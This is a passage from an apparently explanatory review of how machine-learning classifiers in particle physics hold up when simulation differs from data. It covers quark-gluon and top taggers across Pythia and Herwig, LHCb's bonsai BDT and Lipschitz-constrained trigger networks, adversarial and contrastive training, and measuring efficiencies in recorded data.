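where p_q and p_g are the densities for quark and gluon jets. Dividing by p_g(x), which does not depend on κ, leaves 1 − κ + κℓ(x), where ℓ(x) = p_q(x)/p_g(x). A classifier trained on equal numbers of each class approximates f = p_q/(p_q + p_g), so ℓ = f/(1 − f). A jet with a score of 0.8, for example, is four times as probable under the quark density as under the gluon density. The estimate of κ is the value that maximises the sum of ln(1 − κ + κℓ(x)) over all the jets.

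They repeated the study ten times with retrained networks. They also tried a calibration, in which they trained more networks to tell Pythia jets from Herwig jets and used the scores to reweight one program's jets to resemble the other's.

| True fraction | Network | Pythia jets | Herwig jets | Herwig jets, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Large | 0.490 ± 0.005 | 0.296 ± 0.007 | 0.529 ± 0.006 |
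| 0.50 | Small | 0.504 ± 0.013 | 0.336 ± 0.016 | 0.478 ± 0.017 |
| 0.25 | Large | 0.253 ± 0.005 | 0.125 ± 0.005 | 0.305 ± 0.006 |
| 0.25 | Small | 0.258 ± 0.013 | 0.157 ± 0.014 | 0.268 ± 0.013 |

Both networks were accurate on Pythia jets and badly wrong on Herwig jets. The small network's error was somewhat lower, at 0.164 compared with 0.204 for a true fraction of 0.50. After calibration, Gambhir and colleagues count only the small network as unbiased, because its estimates lie within two standard errors of the truth.

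That verdict partly reflects the small network's lower precision. At a true fraction of 0.50, the calibrated errors are similar, 0.029 for the large network and 0.022 for the small one. The large network's estimate is 4.8 standard errors from the truth and the small network's is 1.3, mainly because the small network's standard error is almost three times as large. The result at 0.25 is more convincing, since the large network is off by 0.055 and the small one by 0.018. Each calibration network was the same size as the classifier it corrected, so the study does not show whether the remaining bias came from the classifier or from the reweighting.

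### What counts as complexity

The number of adjustable weights is a poor measure of complexity in this sense. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) compared six networks for identifying top-quark jets, all trained on about 9 million jets from a detailed simulation of the detector. One network used 15 high-level quantities and the others used the particles in the jet. The table below gives background rejection, which is 1 divided by the background efficiency, so higher is better.

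| Network | Weights | AUC | Background rejection at 50% signal efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 (treats the jet as an image) | 1,499,585 | 0.872 | 18.4 |
| Energy-flow network | 959,251 | 0.894 | 23.8 |
| Network with high-level inputs | 133,381 | 0.937 | 47.2 |
| Dense network | 876,641 | 0.945 | 73.0 |
| Particle-flow network | 754,501 | 0.950 | 92.7 |
| ParticleNet (links neighbouring particles) | 764,887 | 0.961 | 155.8 |

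The collaboration estimated each network's uncertainty by altering the test jets within the known errors of the detector and by swapping in other models of the shower and hadronisation. Among the five networks that use individual particles, uncertainty grew with background rejection, except in ResNet 50, which had a large uncertainty and the worst performance. For every network, physics modelling contributed much more uncertainty than detector effects did.

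ParticleNet has about 20% fewer weights than the energy-flow network, yet it was much more sensitive to the models of the shower and hadronisation. The two networks differ in the information they can use. An energy-flow network multiplies each particle's contribution by its energy, so low-energy particles, which the simulation describes least reliably, hardly affect the score, whereas ParticleNet has no such restriction.

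The ATLAS procedure is approximate, but the collaboration checked it against recorded data for the network with high-level inputs. The measured difference in signal efficiency between data and simulation was smaller than the estimated uncertainty at every jet momentum it tested.

Garcia Caffaro, Moult and Shimmin (2025), in *Energy-Energy Flow Networks*, isolated the effect of hadronisation. They simulated jets from Z bosons and from ordinary quarks and gluons in Pythia, and saved each event before and after hadronisation. They trained five networks on the hadronised jets and measured how much each jet's score changed when hadronisation was left out. The scores changed least for the energy-flow network, which also rejected the least background, and most for ParticleNet, which rejected the most.

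They also built networks that process pairs of particles. The version with energy weighting rejected almost as many background jets for each one accepted as the version without it (1,236 against 1,306), and it was more robust. Here, most of the gain from a richer model did not depend on the poorly simulated details.

In a toy search for Z bosons, ParticleNet gave the most significant result when there were no systematic uncertainties. Garcia Caffaro and colleagues then added an uncertainty of about 20% on the background, based on a tenth of the change due to hadronisation. The significance fell drastically for ParticleNet and the particle-flow network, and much less for the two energy-weighted networks. The researchers chose the one-tenth fraction themselves, and a smaller one would have favoured ParticleNet more.

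The pair network without energy weighting did unexpectedly well in this search. It was more accurate and more robust than the plain particle-flow network, even though it can use more information. Small networks can also be fragile. When researchers tested networks with adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to do the most damage, the smallest network degraded most.

### Are Herwig jets simply harder to separate?

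As with smearing, part of the drop in AUC from Pythia to Herwig may be unavoidable for any classifier, because Herwig's jets may be harder to tell apart. Training and testing the same classifier on Herwig would measure that part.

Butter, Dillon and colleagues (2022) did this in *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging* with a version of ParticleNet and three programs, the third being Sherpa. They trained on 400,000 jets from each program and tested on all three. The table gives the AUC.

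| Tested on | Trained on Pythia | Trained on Sherpa | Trained on Herwig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
| Sherpa | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Herwig | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.833 |

The network trained on Pythia drops from 0.900 on Pythia jets to 0.804 on Herwig jets, a loss of 0.096. A network trained on Herwig reaches 0.833 on the same Herwig jets, so 0.067 of the loss, about 70%, comes from Herwig's jets being harder to separate, and 0.029 comes from training on the wrong program. On Sherpa jets, training on the wrong program accounts for 0.007 of a 0.044 loss. The network trained on Herwig scores 0.053 higher on Pythia jets than on Herwig jets. The usual definition gives it poor resilience even though its performance improves.

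Butter and colleagues traced most of the difference to the number of particles in a jet. Gluons radiate more than quarks, so gluon jets contain more particles, and this number is the best single quantity for telling the two apart. The programs roughly agree on quark jets, but the distribution for gluon jets peaks at about 45 to 50 particles in Pythia and about 40 in Herwig, closer to the quark jets. Even a simple cut on the number of particles, with no complex model, separates Herwig jets less well. The programs must also differ in other ways, because if Herwig's gluon jets only looked more like quark jets, the networks of Gambhir and colleagues should have overestimated the quark fraction, but they underestimated it.

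Other studies that applied this control also found that the choice of training program mattered less than the choice of test jets:

- Aguilar-Saavedra, Collins and Mishra (2017), in *A generic anti-QCD jet tagger*, trained networks on 17 quantities that describe a jet's internal structure. The networks mostly did worse on Herwig jets whichever program they had trained on. For a hypothetical particle that decays into four quarks, however, the network trained on Pythia did significantly worse on Herwig jets than the one trained on Herwig.
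- Aguilar-Saavedra (2022), in *Taming modeling uncertainties with Mass Unspecific Supervised Tagging*, repeated the comparison for 18 kinds of signal, adding the jet's mass and momentum to the inputs. The two networks performed almost identically on W-boson jets, which contain two quarks, and slightly differently on jets with three or four.
- Kagan (2020), in *Image-Based Jet Analysis*, describes an ATLAS network for quark and gluon jets that did about as well on Pythia jets after training on Herwig as after training on Pythia. Kagan suggests that the networks learn similar information from both programs, and that the programs differ in how strongly the jets express it.

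Simple classifiers can also vary a lot between simulation programs. Barnard, Dawe and colleagues (2016), in *Parton Shower Uncertainties in Jet Substructure Analyses with Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image network to recognise W bosons and found that its background rejection differed by up to 50% between programs. According to Aguilar-Saavedra, the network's signal efficiency at a background rejection of 10 ranged from 0.40 to 0.56 across the programs. A classifier using only the jet's mass and a measure of its two-part structure varied just as much, from 0.35 to 0.52.

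These results weaken the evidence from the frontier. Suppose Pythia and Herwig agree on the broad features of jets, but the fine details separate the classes better in Pythia. A classifier that uses only broad features will score the same on both. A classifier that uses everything will score higher than the first on Pythia and lose some of that lead on Herwig, even if it is the best possible classifier for both. It would look less resilient, although replacing it with the simpler model would only make results worse. Gambhir and colleagues, the ATLAS Collaboration, and Garcia Caffaro and colleagues all kept the training program fixed, so their comparisons cannot separate this effect from a real mismatch.

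The quark-fraction study is less open to this objection. If the network's estimate of ℓ(x) were correct for Herwig, more overlap between quark and gluon jets would make the estimated fraction less precise but would not shift it systematically. The shift from 0.50 to about 0.3 therefore shows that both networks had learned something that was wrong for Herwig. The small network's advantage is evidence for the complexity view, but the comparison is between two networks of the same type.

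### Whether the scans included trees

None of the frontier studies included decision trees. Gambhir and colleagues scanned networks and single physical quantities, and the ATLAS Collaboration, Butter and colleagues, and Garcia Caffaro and colleagues tested only networks. Their results can support the claim that complexity matters among networks, but they cannot show that it matters more than the choice between networks and trees.

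Sahu and Ghosh (2023) did include a BDT in *ML-Based Top Taggers*. They trained it on high-level quantities such as the jet's mass, and trained an image network and a graph network (which, like ParticleNet, links particles) on low-level data. They used Pythia jets for all the training, then replaced only the background jets with Herwig jets for the test. The table gives the background rejection at 50% signal efficiency.

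| Classifier | Detector data | Pythia background | Herwig background | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDT | Calorimeter | 467 | 398 | −15% |
| Image network | Calorimeter | 211 | 178 | −16% |
| Graph network | Calorimeter | 444 | 341 | −23% |
| BDT | Calorimeter and tracks | 579 | 610 | +5% |
| Image network | Calorimeter and tracks | 423 | 299 | −29% |
| Graph network | Calorimeter and tracks | 1,322 | 789 | −40% |
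| BDT with the graph network's score as an extra input | Calorimeter and tracks | 1,736 | 1,666 | −4% |

With tracks, which resolve finer detail than the calorimeter (the part of the detector that measures energy), the networks performed better but were less stable, as the complexity view predicts. The BDT was the most stable of the simple classifiers, but Sahu and Ghosh attribute this to its inputs, which depend little on the simulation program, and they did not train a network on the same inputs. The graph network still rejected more background on Herwig jets than the BDT did, 789 against 610. Sahu and Ghosh did not train any classifier on Herwig, so some of each change may again come from the jets themselves.

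The combined classifier had the highest rejection on both kinds of background, and its rejection hardly changed between them. Its trees could use the network's fine detail while still relying on the stable quantities. The stability is less certain than it appears in the table, because only about 115 of the roughly 200,000 background test jets would pass this cut, giving a statistical uncertainty of about 9%. At 70% signal efficiency, where more jets pass, the combined classifier lost 19% of its rejection, compared with 31% for the graph network alone.

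## The case that networks can be built to resist shifts

Some physicists think a classifier is sensitive to shifts when nothing limits how much its score can change as its inputs change, and that its designers can impose such a limit. The energy-weighted jet networks are a partial example, because low-energy particles can hardly affect their scores.

The best-developed example comes from LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider that studies particles containing a beauty quark. LHCb used BDTs to select these particles in Runs 1 and 2 of the collider. In Run 3, which began in 2022, it replaced the BDTs with networks whose output can change only by a mathematically limited amount when the inputs change slightly.

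### Selecting events in real time

LHCb cannot store the data from all its collisions. In 2011 its detector produced about a terabyte per second, and a system called the trigger chose which events to keep and permanently discarded the rest.

Beauty particles travel about a centimetre before they decay, so the tracks of their decay products meet at a point away from the collision. The topological trigger selects events with this pattern. Physicists train its classifier on simulated events and set the threshold according to how much data they can store.

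The detector's alignment and resolution drift while the experiment runs. If a small drift lets much more background through, the trigger fills its storage with useless events. If the drift lowers the signal efficiency, the trigger discards signal events that no later classifier can recover.

### The bonsai BDT

Gligorov and Williams (2012), in *Efficient, reliable and fast high-level triggering using a bonsai boosted decision tree*, describe the classifier that LHCb had used since 2011. They worried that an ordinary boosted decision tree can accept a very narrow range of an input's values because some simulated signal events happened to fall there. If the range is narrower than the detector's resolution, real events move in and out of it as conditions change.

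They solved this by deciding in advance where the trees could split. For each input they chose a short list of dividing lines, spaced more widely than the detector's resolution and its expected variations, and the training algorithm could use only those. They called the result a bonsai BDT because the designer controls how the trees grow. It is also very fast, because the dividing lines cut the space of inputs into a limited number of cells, so physicists can calculate each cell's score once and store it in a table.

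Gligorov and Williams tested the idea on simulated decays. Their two inputs were the momentum perpendicular to the beam and the impact parameter (the distance by which a track misses the collision point), each summed over three tracks. They allowed ten dividing lines per input, and the narrowest range was five times as wide as the detector's resolution. They trained each classifier on decays into four tracks, set it to accept 1% of the background, and tested it on decays into four and five tracks. They then smeared the impact parameters by one extra unit of resolution and measured how much the accepted rate rose.

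| Classifier | Signal efficiency, four tracks | Signal efficiency, five tracks | Rise in accepted rate after smearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cuts on each input | 63% | 55% | 9% |
| Ordinary BDT | 77% | 68% | 55% |
| Bonsai BDT | 74% | 69% | 10% |

The bonsai BDT lost 3 percentage points of efficiency on the decays it was trained on, gained 1 point on the others, and was almost as stable as the simple cuts. Both BDTs consist of trees, so the difference between 55% and 10% comes entirely from where the trees could split. At MiniBooNE, the network's loss under 10% smearing was at most about twice the BDT's. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the design of the trees mattered more in the bonsai example than the choice between trees and networks did at MiniBooNE.

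The bonsai BDT also did well in practice. Gligorov and Williams report that it ran without fundamental changes or retuning through the misalignments that followed each winter shutdown and an increase in collision energy from 7 to 8 TeV. LHCb did not run an ordinary BDT alongside it, so we know the bonsai version was stable enough, but not how much the restriction helped.

LHCb kept the approach for Run 2. *LHCb Topological Trigger Reoptimization* (Likhomanenko, Ilten and colleagues, 2015) compared several classifiers and chose MatrixNet, a newer boosted-tree algorithm. In a simpler selection with two inputs, MatrixNet's boundary was also judged better than a neural network's. Converting MatrixNet to the bonsai format lowered its signal efficiency, so the restriction reduced performance here too. According to *Design and performance of the LHCb trigger and full real-time reconstruction* (2018),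 the Run 2 trigger used discretised inputs to run faster and to limit how much its performance varied with detector conditions.

### Limiting a network's response

Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, describe the change from BDTs to networks. The design comes from Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*; Williams had also worked on the bonsai BDT. It starts from a condition on the network's score g. For any two events x and y,

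|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ λ × (|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|)

The Lipschitz constant λ is an upper limit on how much the score can change per unit change of the inputs. The sum in brackets is the total change over all n inputs.

An ordinary network has no such limit chosen in advance, because training can make its weights as large as the examples favour. To see how to impose one, consider a network with three layers of weights:

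g(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of weights, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are constants, and σ is the nonlinear function between layers. The limit follows in four steps.

1. Compare the first layer's results for x and y. The constants b₁ cancel, so the difference is W₁ times the difference between the inputs.
2. Each column of W₁ holds the weights that multiply one input. If that input changes by d, the layer's results change in total by at most d times the sum of the column's absolute weights. The total change is therefore at most N₁ times the total input change, where N₁ is the largest column sum. Mathematicians call N₁ the 1-norm of the table.
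3. Choose a function σ that never increases the total difference between two sets of numbers.
4. Repeat the argument for the other layers. The score changes by at most N₁ × N₂ × N₃ times the total input change.

Keeping the product N₁N₂N₃ at or below λ therefore guarantees the condition. Kitouni and colleagues do this by giving each of the m layers an equal share, λ^(1/m). After each training step, they scale down any column whose absolute weights sum to more than this share. With λ = 2 and three layers, the share is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The absolute values of a column with weights 0.9, −0.6 and 0.3 sum to 1.8, so its weights become 0.63, −0.42 and 0.21.

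### Why the network sorts numbers

The most common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. It meets the condition in step 3, but it can keep a network from reaching the full slope that λ allows. Suppose a network with λ = 1 must reproduce the absolute value |x|, which never changes faster than x does. The first layer can calculate x/2 and −x/2, since the column sum is then 1. ReLU sets one of the two to zero, and adding the results gives only |x|/2.

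Kitouni and colleagues use GroupSort, a function that sorts a group of numbers into ascending order. Sorting x/2 and −x/2 gives −|x|/2 and |x|/2, which the last layer can combine with weights −1 and 1 to get exactly |x|. Sorting keeps every number, so the network can reach the maximum slope it is allowed.

In *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) note that others have proved that sorting networks can approximate any function that obeys the limit, but for a slightly different way of scaling the weights. There is no such proof for the version LHCb uses, although Nolte and his colleagues report finding no function that a deep enough network could not fit.

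### Making the score rise with chosen inputs

LHCb also wanted the score to rise with certain inputs, so that an event far from the collision point would never lose score for being even farther away. Such an event might contain an unknown long-lived particle, which no simulated training sample could include. Kitouni and colleagues get this property by adding a term to the limited network:

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the chosen inputs)

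The slope of g in each input lies between −λ and λ. Adding λ to the slope for each chosen input moves that range to between 0 and 2λ, so f is monotonic in those inputs, meaning it never falls when one of them rises and the rest stay the same.

The construction works because the condition adds up the absolute input changes, which limits each input's slope separately. With ordinary straight-line distance, the slopes would share one limit. For two chosen inputs, the slopes of g could not both be −λ, so f could never ignore both inputs at once, even where neither was useful.

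### A worked limit

Suppose a network has λ = 2 and four inputs, rescaled so that typical values are around 1. Its score must rise with the first two inputs. In the real detector, each input is slightly higher than in the simulation.

| Input | Shift | Allowed slope | Possible change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | +0.02 | 0 to 4 | 0 to +0.08 |
| Displacement | +0.05 | 0 to 4 | 0 to +0.20 |
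| Quality of the decay point | +0.03 | −2 to 2 | −0.06 to +0.06 |
| Flight distance | +0.05 | −2 to 2 | −0.10 to +0.10 |
| All four | | | −0.16 to +0.44 |

The network's score f cannot move outside the last range, however the network was trained. If the usual formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into a probability, an event with f = 1 starts at 0.73 and stays between 0.70 and 0.81. Only events whose f starts less than 0.44 below the cut can newly pass it, and only events whose f starts less than 0.16 above it can drop out.

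The limit applies only to each event's score. The change in efficiency also depends on how many events lie close to the cut. For the earlier toy classifier with Gaussian scores, raising every background score by the full 0.44 would increase the background efficiency from 2.3% to 5.9%. Real shifts would rarely move every score that far, but the guarantee allows it.

The value of λ is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores. Dividing all scores and the cut by ten divides λ by ten, yet the classifier selects the same events. Kitouni and colleagues similarly note that a network with λ = 1 can reproduce the boundary of any accurate classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant. The limit probably helps because training rewards confident scores. A network that cannot change its score quickly needs a wide range of inputs to reach a confident score, so it gains little from narrower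 features.

The limit depends on the units of the inputs. Schulte and colleagues expressed momenta in GeV and took logarithms of the measures of fit quality, which brought the inputs to similar ranges. They clipped values to within five standard deviations of the mean. They scanned values of λ and chose 1.75 for pairs of tracks and 2.0 for triplets, low enough that changes within the detector's resolution could not alter the score much.

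### The network against a monotonic BDT

Kitouni and colleagues compared three classifiers on a simplified version of the trigger problem with two inputs, the summed momentum and the displacement of a pair of tracks. The classifiers were an ordinary network, the constrained network with the same layers and units, and a BDT with 1,000 trees and a built-in monotonic constraint.

The ordinary network rejected pairs with very large displacements. In the simulation, pairs from falsely reconstructed tracks and from particles striking detector material outnumber beauty decays at those displacements. Rejecting pairs in that region gave the highest overall efficiency on the training sample, but the efficiency was lower for beauty particles that lived longer.

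The monotonic BDT and the constrained network both solved this problem. Their efficiency was nearly uniform for lifetimes above a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), although their efficiency averaged over all lifetimes fell by a few percent. The boundary between accepted and rejected pairs was smooth for the network and jagged for the BDT. To measure how often beauty particles have a given momentum, physicists sort them into momentum intervals and correct each interval for the trigger's efficiency. A jagged boundary can change the efficiency sharply inside an interval, which makes the correction difficult.

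Kitouni and colleagues measured the efficiency of a constrained network with four inputs on 24 beauty decays and 17 charm decays at the planned Run 3 cut. They describe the loss relative to the ordinary network as small, but show it only in a figure. They trained the constrained network about 1,000 times from different random starting points, and the results differed by about 0.1%. It ran four times faster than the BDT that LHCb had planned to use.

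The comparison supports using the constrained network for the trigger, but it does not show that the network is more stable than a BDT. Kitouni and colleagues do not report shifting the test events, so their claim of robustness rests on the mathematical limit. They also did not use a bonsai BDT in the test. The closest to a direct comparison would be testing the constrained network against a bonsai BDT with monotonic constraints on shifted events, which the paper does not include.

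A BDT can use monotonic constraints, which worked in this test, but it cannot have a Lipschitz limit. Its score jumps at each dividing line, so even a tiny shift can change the score of an event just below a line. The bonsai restriction limits how close together the jumps can be, so a small shift affects fewer events, but it does not limit how much any one event's score can change.

### Larger shifts and busier collisions

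The guaranteed limit on the change in score grows in proportion to the shift in the inputs. If each input in the worked example rose by 0.5, the score could rise by as much as 6, enough to take an event from near-certain background to near-certain signal. So the limit protects against small errors in calibration and resolution, but gives almost no protection when the simulation gets the physics badly wrong.

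Constraining a network also does not ensure that it does what physicists want. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023), in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, tested a constrained network with nine inputs, four of them monotonic, on simulated beauty decays left out of its training. It accepted more of the very displaced decays than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the others. But its efficiency fell at the largest displacements. The monotonic guarantee holds only while the other inputs stay the same, and in very displaced decays those inputs can look more like background.

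The problem grew in Run 3, when the average number of visible collisions per beam crossing rose from 1.1 to 5.3 (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026, *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*). The software can then attach a track from one collision to a decay point from another, which makes the decay appear long-lived. These false candidates dominate the background at long lifetimes, so the network learns to penalise long lifetimes.

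Albrecht and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a penalty during training whenever the score depended too much on lifetime. They tested two versions of the penalty on simulated decays and fitted a straight line to the efficiency at lifetimes above 4 picoseconds.

| Training | Change in efficiency per picosecond, pairs of tracks | Change in efficiency per picosecond, triplets |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −2.5 ± 0.4 points | −2.2 ± 0.3 points |
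| Distance correlation | −1.3 ± 0.5 points | −0.9 ± 0.1 points |
| Moment decomposition | −1.1 ± 0.2 points | −0.7 ± 0.6 points |

Moment decomposition, which allows some dependence at short lifetimes, worked better. For pairs, the fitted lines give an efficiency of 61% at 4 picoseconds with or without this penalty. At 10 picoseconds, if the lines hold that far, the efficiency is 46% without the penalty and 54% with it. LHCb also dropped some of the monotonic constraints on triplets after 2024. The limits on the weights stayed useful, but physicists still had to identify this particular problem and train against it.

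Constrained networks can classify well. Nolte and colleagues tested them on six public data sets from fields such as medicine and finance, where they matched or beat other monotonic models, sometimes with far fewer weights. On one data set, a network with 37 weights predicted reoffending with 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for another monotonic model with 23,112 weights. These tests did not measure how much accuracy constrained networks lose relative to unconstrained networks or BDTs. Kitouni and colleagues also warn that the usual training penalties can work poorly for constrained networks, because they reward confident scores that the limit may not allow.

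### Adversarial training

Physicists can also leave a network's structure unchanged and train it on altered events. Adversarial training uses adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to increase the network's penalty. The simplest method calculates whether raising or lowering each input would increase the penalty, then moves every input a small step ε in that direction.

Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, applied this method to networks that identify which kind of quark started a jet. They used about 11.5 million simulated jets, each with 184 inputs, and a network with five hidden layers of 100 units. Before each training step, they moved the inputs by 0.01 standard deviations (ε = 0.01) in the direction that would increase the network's error, recalculating that direction as the weights changed.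 The network was therefore trained only on altered jets.

| Training | AUC, charm against light jets | Loss under worst-case shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.759 | about 21% |
| Adversarial | 0.757 | 8.2% |

The robustness cost almost nothing on unaltered jets. For bottom against light jets, the AUC was 0.946 with either training.

This test favours the adversarially trained network, because the test shifts were of the kind it had trained on. An error in the simulation does not depend on a network's weights and is unlikely to push every input in the direction that most harms its performance. Stein (2023), in *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, acknowledges this and reports that adversarial training also helped when all inputs moved up, all moved down, or changed at random. These results are more relevant, because such shifts resemble the MiniBooNE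 distortions and do not depend on the network, but Stein does not give the size of the gains.

Some evidence from recorded data also supports adversarial training. According to Stein, the CMS Collaboration used it for its next generation of jet classifiers and found a relation between resistance to worst-case shifts and agreement between recorded and simulated jets, most clearly for light jets. Better agreement would mean smaller scale-factor corrections. It does not by itself show that a classifier separates real jets better, since one that ignored most of its inputs could also agree well. Stein also accepts that adversarial training can hardly handle differences in the underlying physics models, such as those between Pythia and Herwig.

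A BDT cannot use this method in the same form, because the method needs the slope of the penalty with respect to each input. A BDT's score is flat except where it jumps, so that slope is zero almost everywhere. An algorithm could instead search for nearby dividing lines that an event might cross, but it would have to be built into the way the trees grow. Any classifier can be trained on randomly smeared events, which may provide some of the benefit.

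### Contrastive learning

Another approach, called contrastive learning, trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to events that differ only in unimportant ways. The algorithm makes altered copies of each event and trains the network to place copies of the same event close together and different events far apart. In the supervised version, events of the same class also count as similar. Physicists then freeze the network and train a small classifier on its descriptions.

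Wilkinson, Radev and Alonso-Monsalve (2025), in *Contrastive Learning for Robust Representations of Neutrino Data*, tested this on simulated three-dimensional images of five kinds of particle in a liquid-argon detector. They altered the images by rotating or moving them, dropping some points, or changing the recorded energies at random. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on the same alterations. They tested all the models on images simulated with random changes to the detector's electronics, such as its gain, noise and reference voltages.

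With an unchanged detector, the ordinary classifier reached 87.3% accuracy and the supervised contrastive method 87.0%. Across the changed detectors, the supervised contrastive method stayed between 84.5% and 87.3%, while the ordinary classifier fell to 54% in one case. Both were trained on the same alterations, so the difference comes from how each method used them. The unsupervised version, which does not use class labels in its first stage, was also stable but less accurate, at 83.0% to 84.1%.

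The result depends on the method, since another remedy did badly. Wilkinson and colleagues also trained a network to keep its internal features from revealing which version of the detector an event came from, much as in the air-shower work at Carpet-3. It reached only 74% on the unchanged detector and 65.3% to 73.5% on the others. They attribute the poor results to the difficulty of this kind of training and the small number of varied examples. All the shifts in the study were simulated, and the largest gap comes from a single set of detector settings, so the successful method still needs a test on recorded data.

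Wilkinson and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, as the final classifier, and found that the choice of classifier made little difference. A BDT could do this last step, but the stability would still come from the network that supplies the features. A BDT could not replace that network, because its trees have no internal description that an algorithm could adjust to bring two copies of an event together.

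### Training on varied simulations

The most direct remedy is to simulate the training events with many different detector settings, as Neal proposed for MiniBooNE in 2006. Wheeler, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Object Detection with Deep Learning for Rare Event Search*, for a nuclear physics experiment at Michigan State University. The experiment had recorded about 68 million events, and they were looking for decays that release a proton and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) almost together. They had no labelled real examples of these decays.

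They first adjusted the simulation until it matched common decays in the recorded data. For each simulated event, they then drew random values within two standard deviations of the best ones for seven quantities, including gas pressure, signal amplification and the spread of the charge. They trained an image network on the results to find particle tracks and the bright spots where particles stop. A separate algorithm looked for double peaks in the signal over time to catch tracks that pointed straight at the sensors.

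Two members of the group checked about 25,000 recorded events by eye and, after closer inspection, kept 135 as genuine candidates. At the loosest threshold, the automatic system found all 135. At a stricter threshold, it found 133, including all 28 of the strongest candidates, with about 30% fewer false alarms. Most of the other remedies lack such a test on recorded data. Besides the varied simulation, the tuning, the separate peak-finding algorithm and the use of a network already trained on ordinary photographs probably also helped.

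Wilkinson and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. When the only alteration they used in contrastive learning was to re-simulate events with different detector settings, the network learned no useful features. Adding these events to their other alterations brought only marginal gains, even on test events with the same changed settings. They concluded that realistic variations were too small to teach the network much, and advised against the method for their problem because of the computing it required. The two studies varied different quantities for different purposes, so varying a simulation may help in one detector and not in another.

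A BDT could have had the same treatment, because only the training events change. The trees would need summary quantities instead of images, but the algorithm that grows them would work as usual. Gligorov and Williams considered a simple version for their BDT, smearing the training events. They observed that smearing would work if physicists knew how much instability to expect, but that in a running detector physicists usually don't know where a problem will occur or how large it will be. They therefore restricted the trees themselves.

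## The case that hidden bias matters more than lost performance

Constrained networks, altered training events and varied simulations all aim to limit how much performance a classifier loses. Nachman argues that physicists should worry more about mispredicting how many events will pass the classifier's cut. If so, whether trees or networks lose more performance matters less than how well physicists know the efficiencies of the classifier they chose.

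### Training, prediction and nature

Physicists use simulation twice. They train the classifier on simulated events, and then run the trained classifier on simulated events to predict how many signal and background events will pass the cut. They often use the same simulation for both steps, but they don't have to. Nachman therefore distinguishes three distributions of the inputs:

- p_train, the distribution in the simulation used for training
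- p_prediction, the distribution in the simulation used to predict the scores
- p_true, the distribution in nature

After training, the weights no longer change, so the classifier is a fixed function that turns measurements into a number. Nachman compares the classifier to the mass of a jet, which physicists also calculate from many measurements. The formula has no uncertainty, so the calculated mass is uncertain only because the measurements are.

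If p_train differs from p_true, the classifier is not optimal, but physicists can still predict its scores correctly as long as p_prediction matches p_true. If p_prediction differs from p_true, the predicted efficiencies are wrong, however good the classifier is.

The earlier toy classifier that adds two inputs can illustrate both cases. Both inputs separate signal from background in the simulation it was trained on, but only one does in nature. Suppose nature supplies 100 signal events and 10,000 background events, and the analyst keeps events with a score above 1. To estimate the signal strength, which is the amount of signal relative to the expected amount, the analyst subtracts the predicted background from the number of events that pass, then divides by the predicted signal. The true signal strength here is 1.

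| Classifier | Simulation used for prediction | Predicted signal | Predicted background | Events that pass | Estimated signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds both inputs | Correct | 31 | 668 | 699 | 1.0 ± 0.9 |
| Uses only the good input | Correct | 38 | 439 | 477 | 1.0 ± 0.6 |
| Adds both inputs | Wrong | 50 | 228 | 699 | 9.4 ± 0.5 |

Training on the wrong simulation raises the uncertainty from 0.6 to 0.9, but using the wrong simulation for the prediction gives a signal nine times too large, with a misleadingly small uncertainty.

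Nachman allows one exception, for analyses that convert the score directly into a likelihood ratio and put it into a standard statistical formula. The formula is valid only if the network has learned the ratio exactly, so errors in training also bias the result. Gambhir and colleagues used scores this way to estimate quark fractions, which is why training on Pythia biased their estimates on Herwig jets. Nachman's remedy is to simulate the whole experiment many times and see how the result is distributed, but this again requires the simulation used for prediction to be correct.

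### Measuring efficiencies in recorded data

Physicists look for errors in the prediction by comparing it with recorded events that they understand well. One way is to count events in a control region, which has almost no signal and a lot of one particular background. *Unbinned inclusive cross-section measurements with machine-learned systematic uncertainties* gives an example from a simulated search for Higgs bosons that decay to tau particles, heavier relatives of the electron. The main signal region should contain about 226 Higgs events and 15,426 events with a pair of top quarks. The number of top-quark events is uncertain by 2%, or about 309 events, which is more than the expected signal.

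A control region with similar jets should contain about 17,700 events, 95% of them with top quarks. Counting them would measure the top-quark background to within about 0.8%, which would reduce its uncertainty in the signal region to about 120 events. The method still relies on the simulation for the ratio of top-quark events in the two regions.

Physicists can also measure a classifier's efficiency directly if they can collect recorded events of a known class. *Identification of heavy-flavour jets with the CMS detector in pp collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2017) does this for classifiers that identify jets from bottom quarks. Top quarks decay to bottom quarks, so events with an electron, a muon and at least two jets are rich in bottom jets. The collaboration selects these jets without using the quantities the classifier relies on, then counts how many pass the cut.

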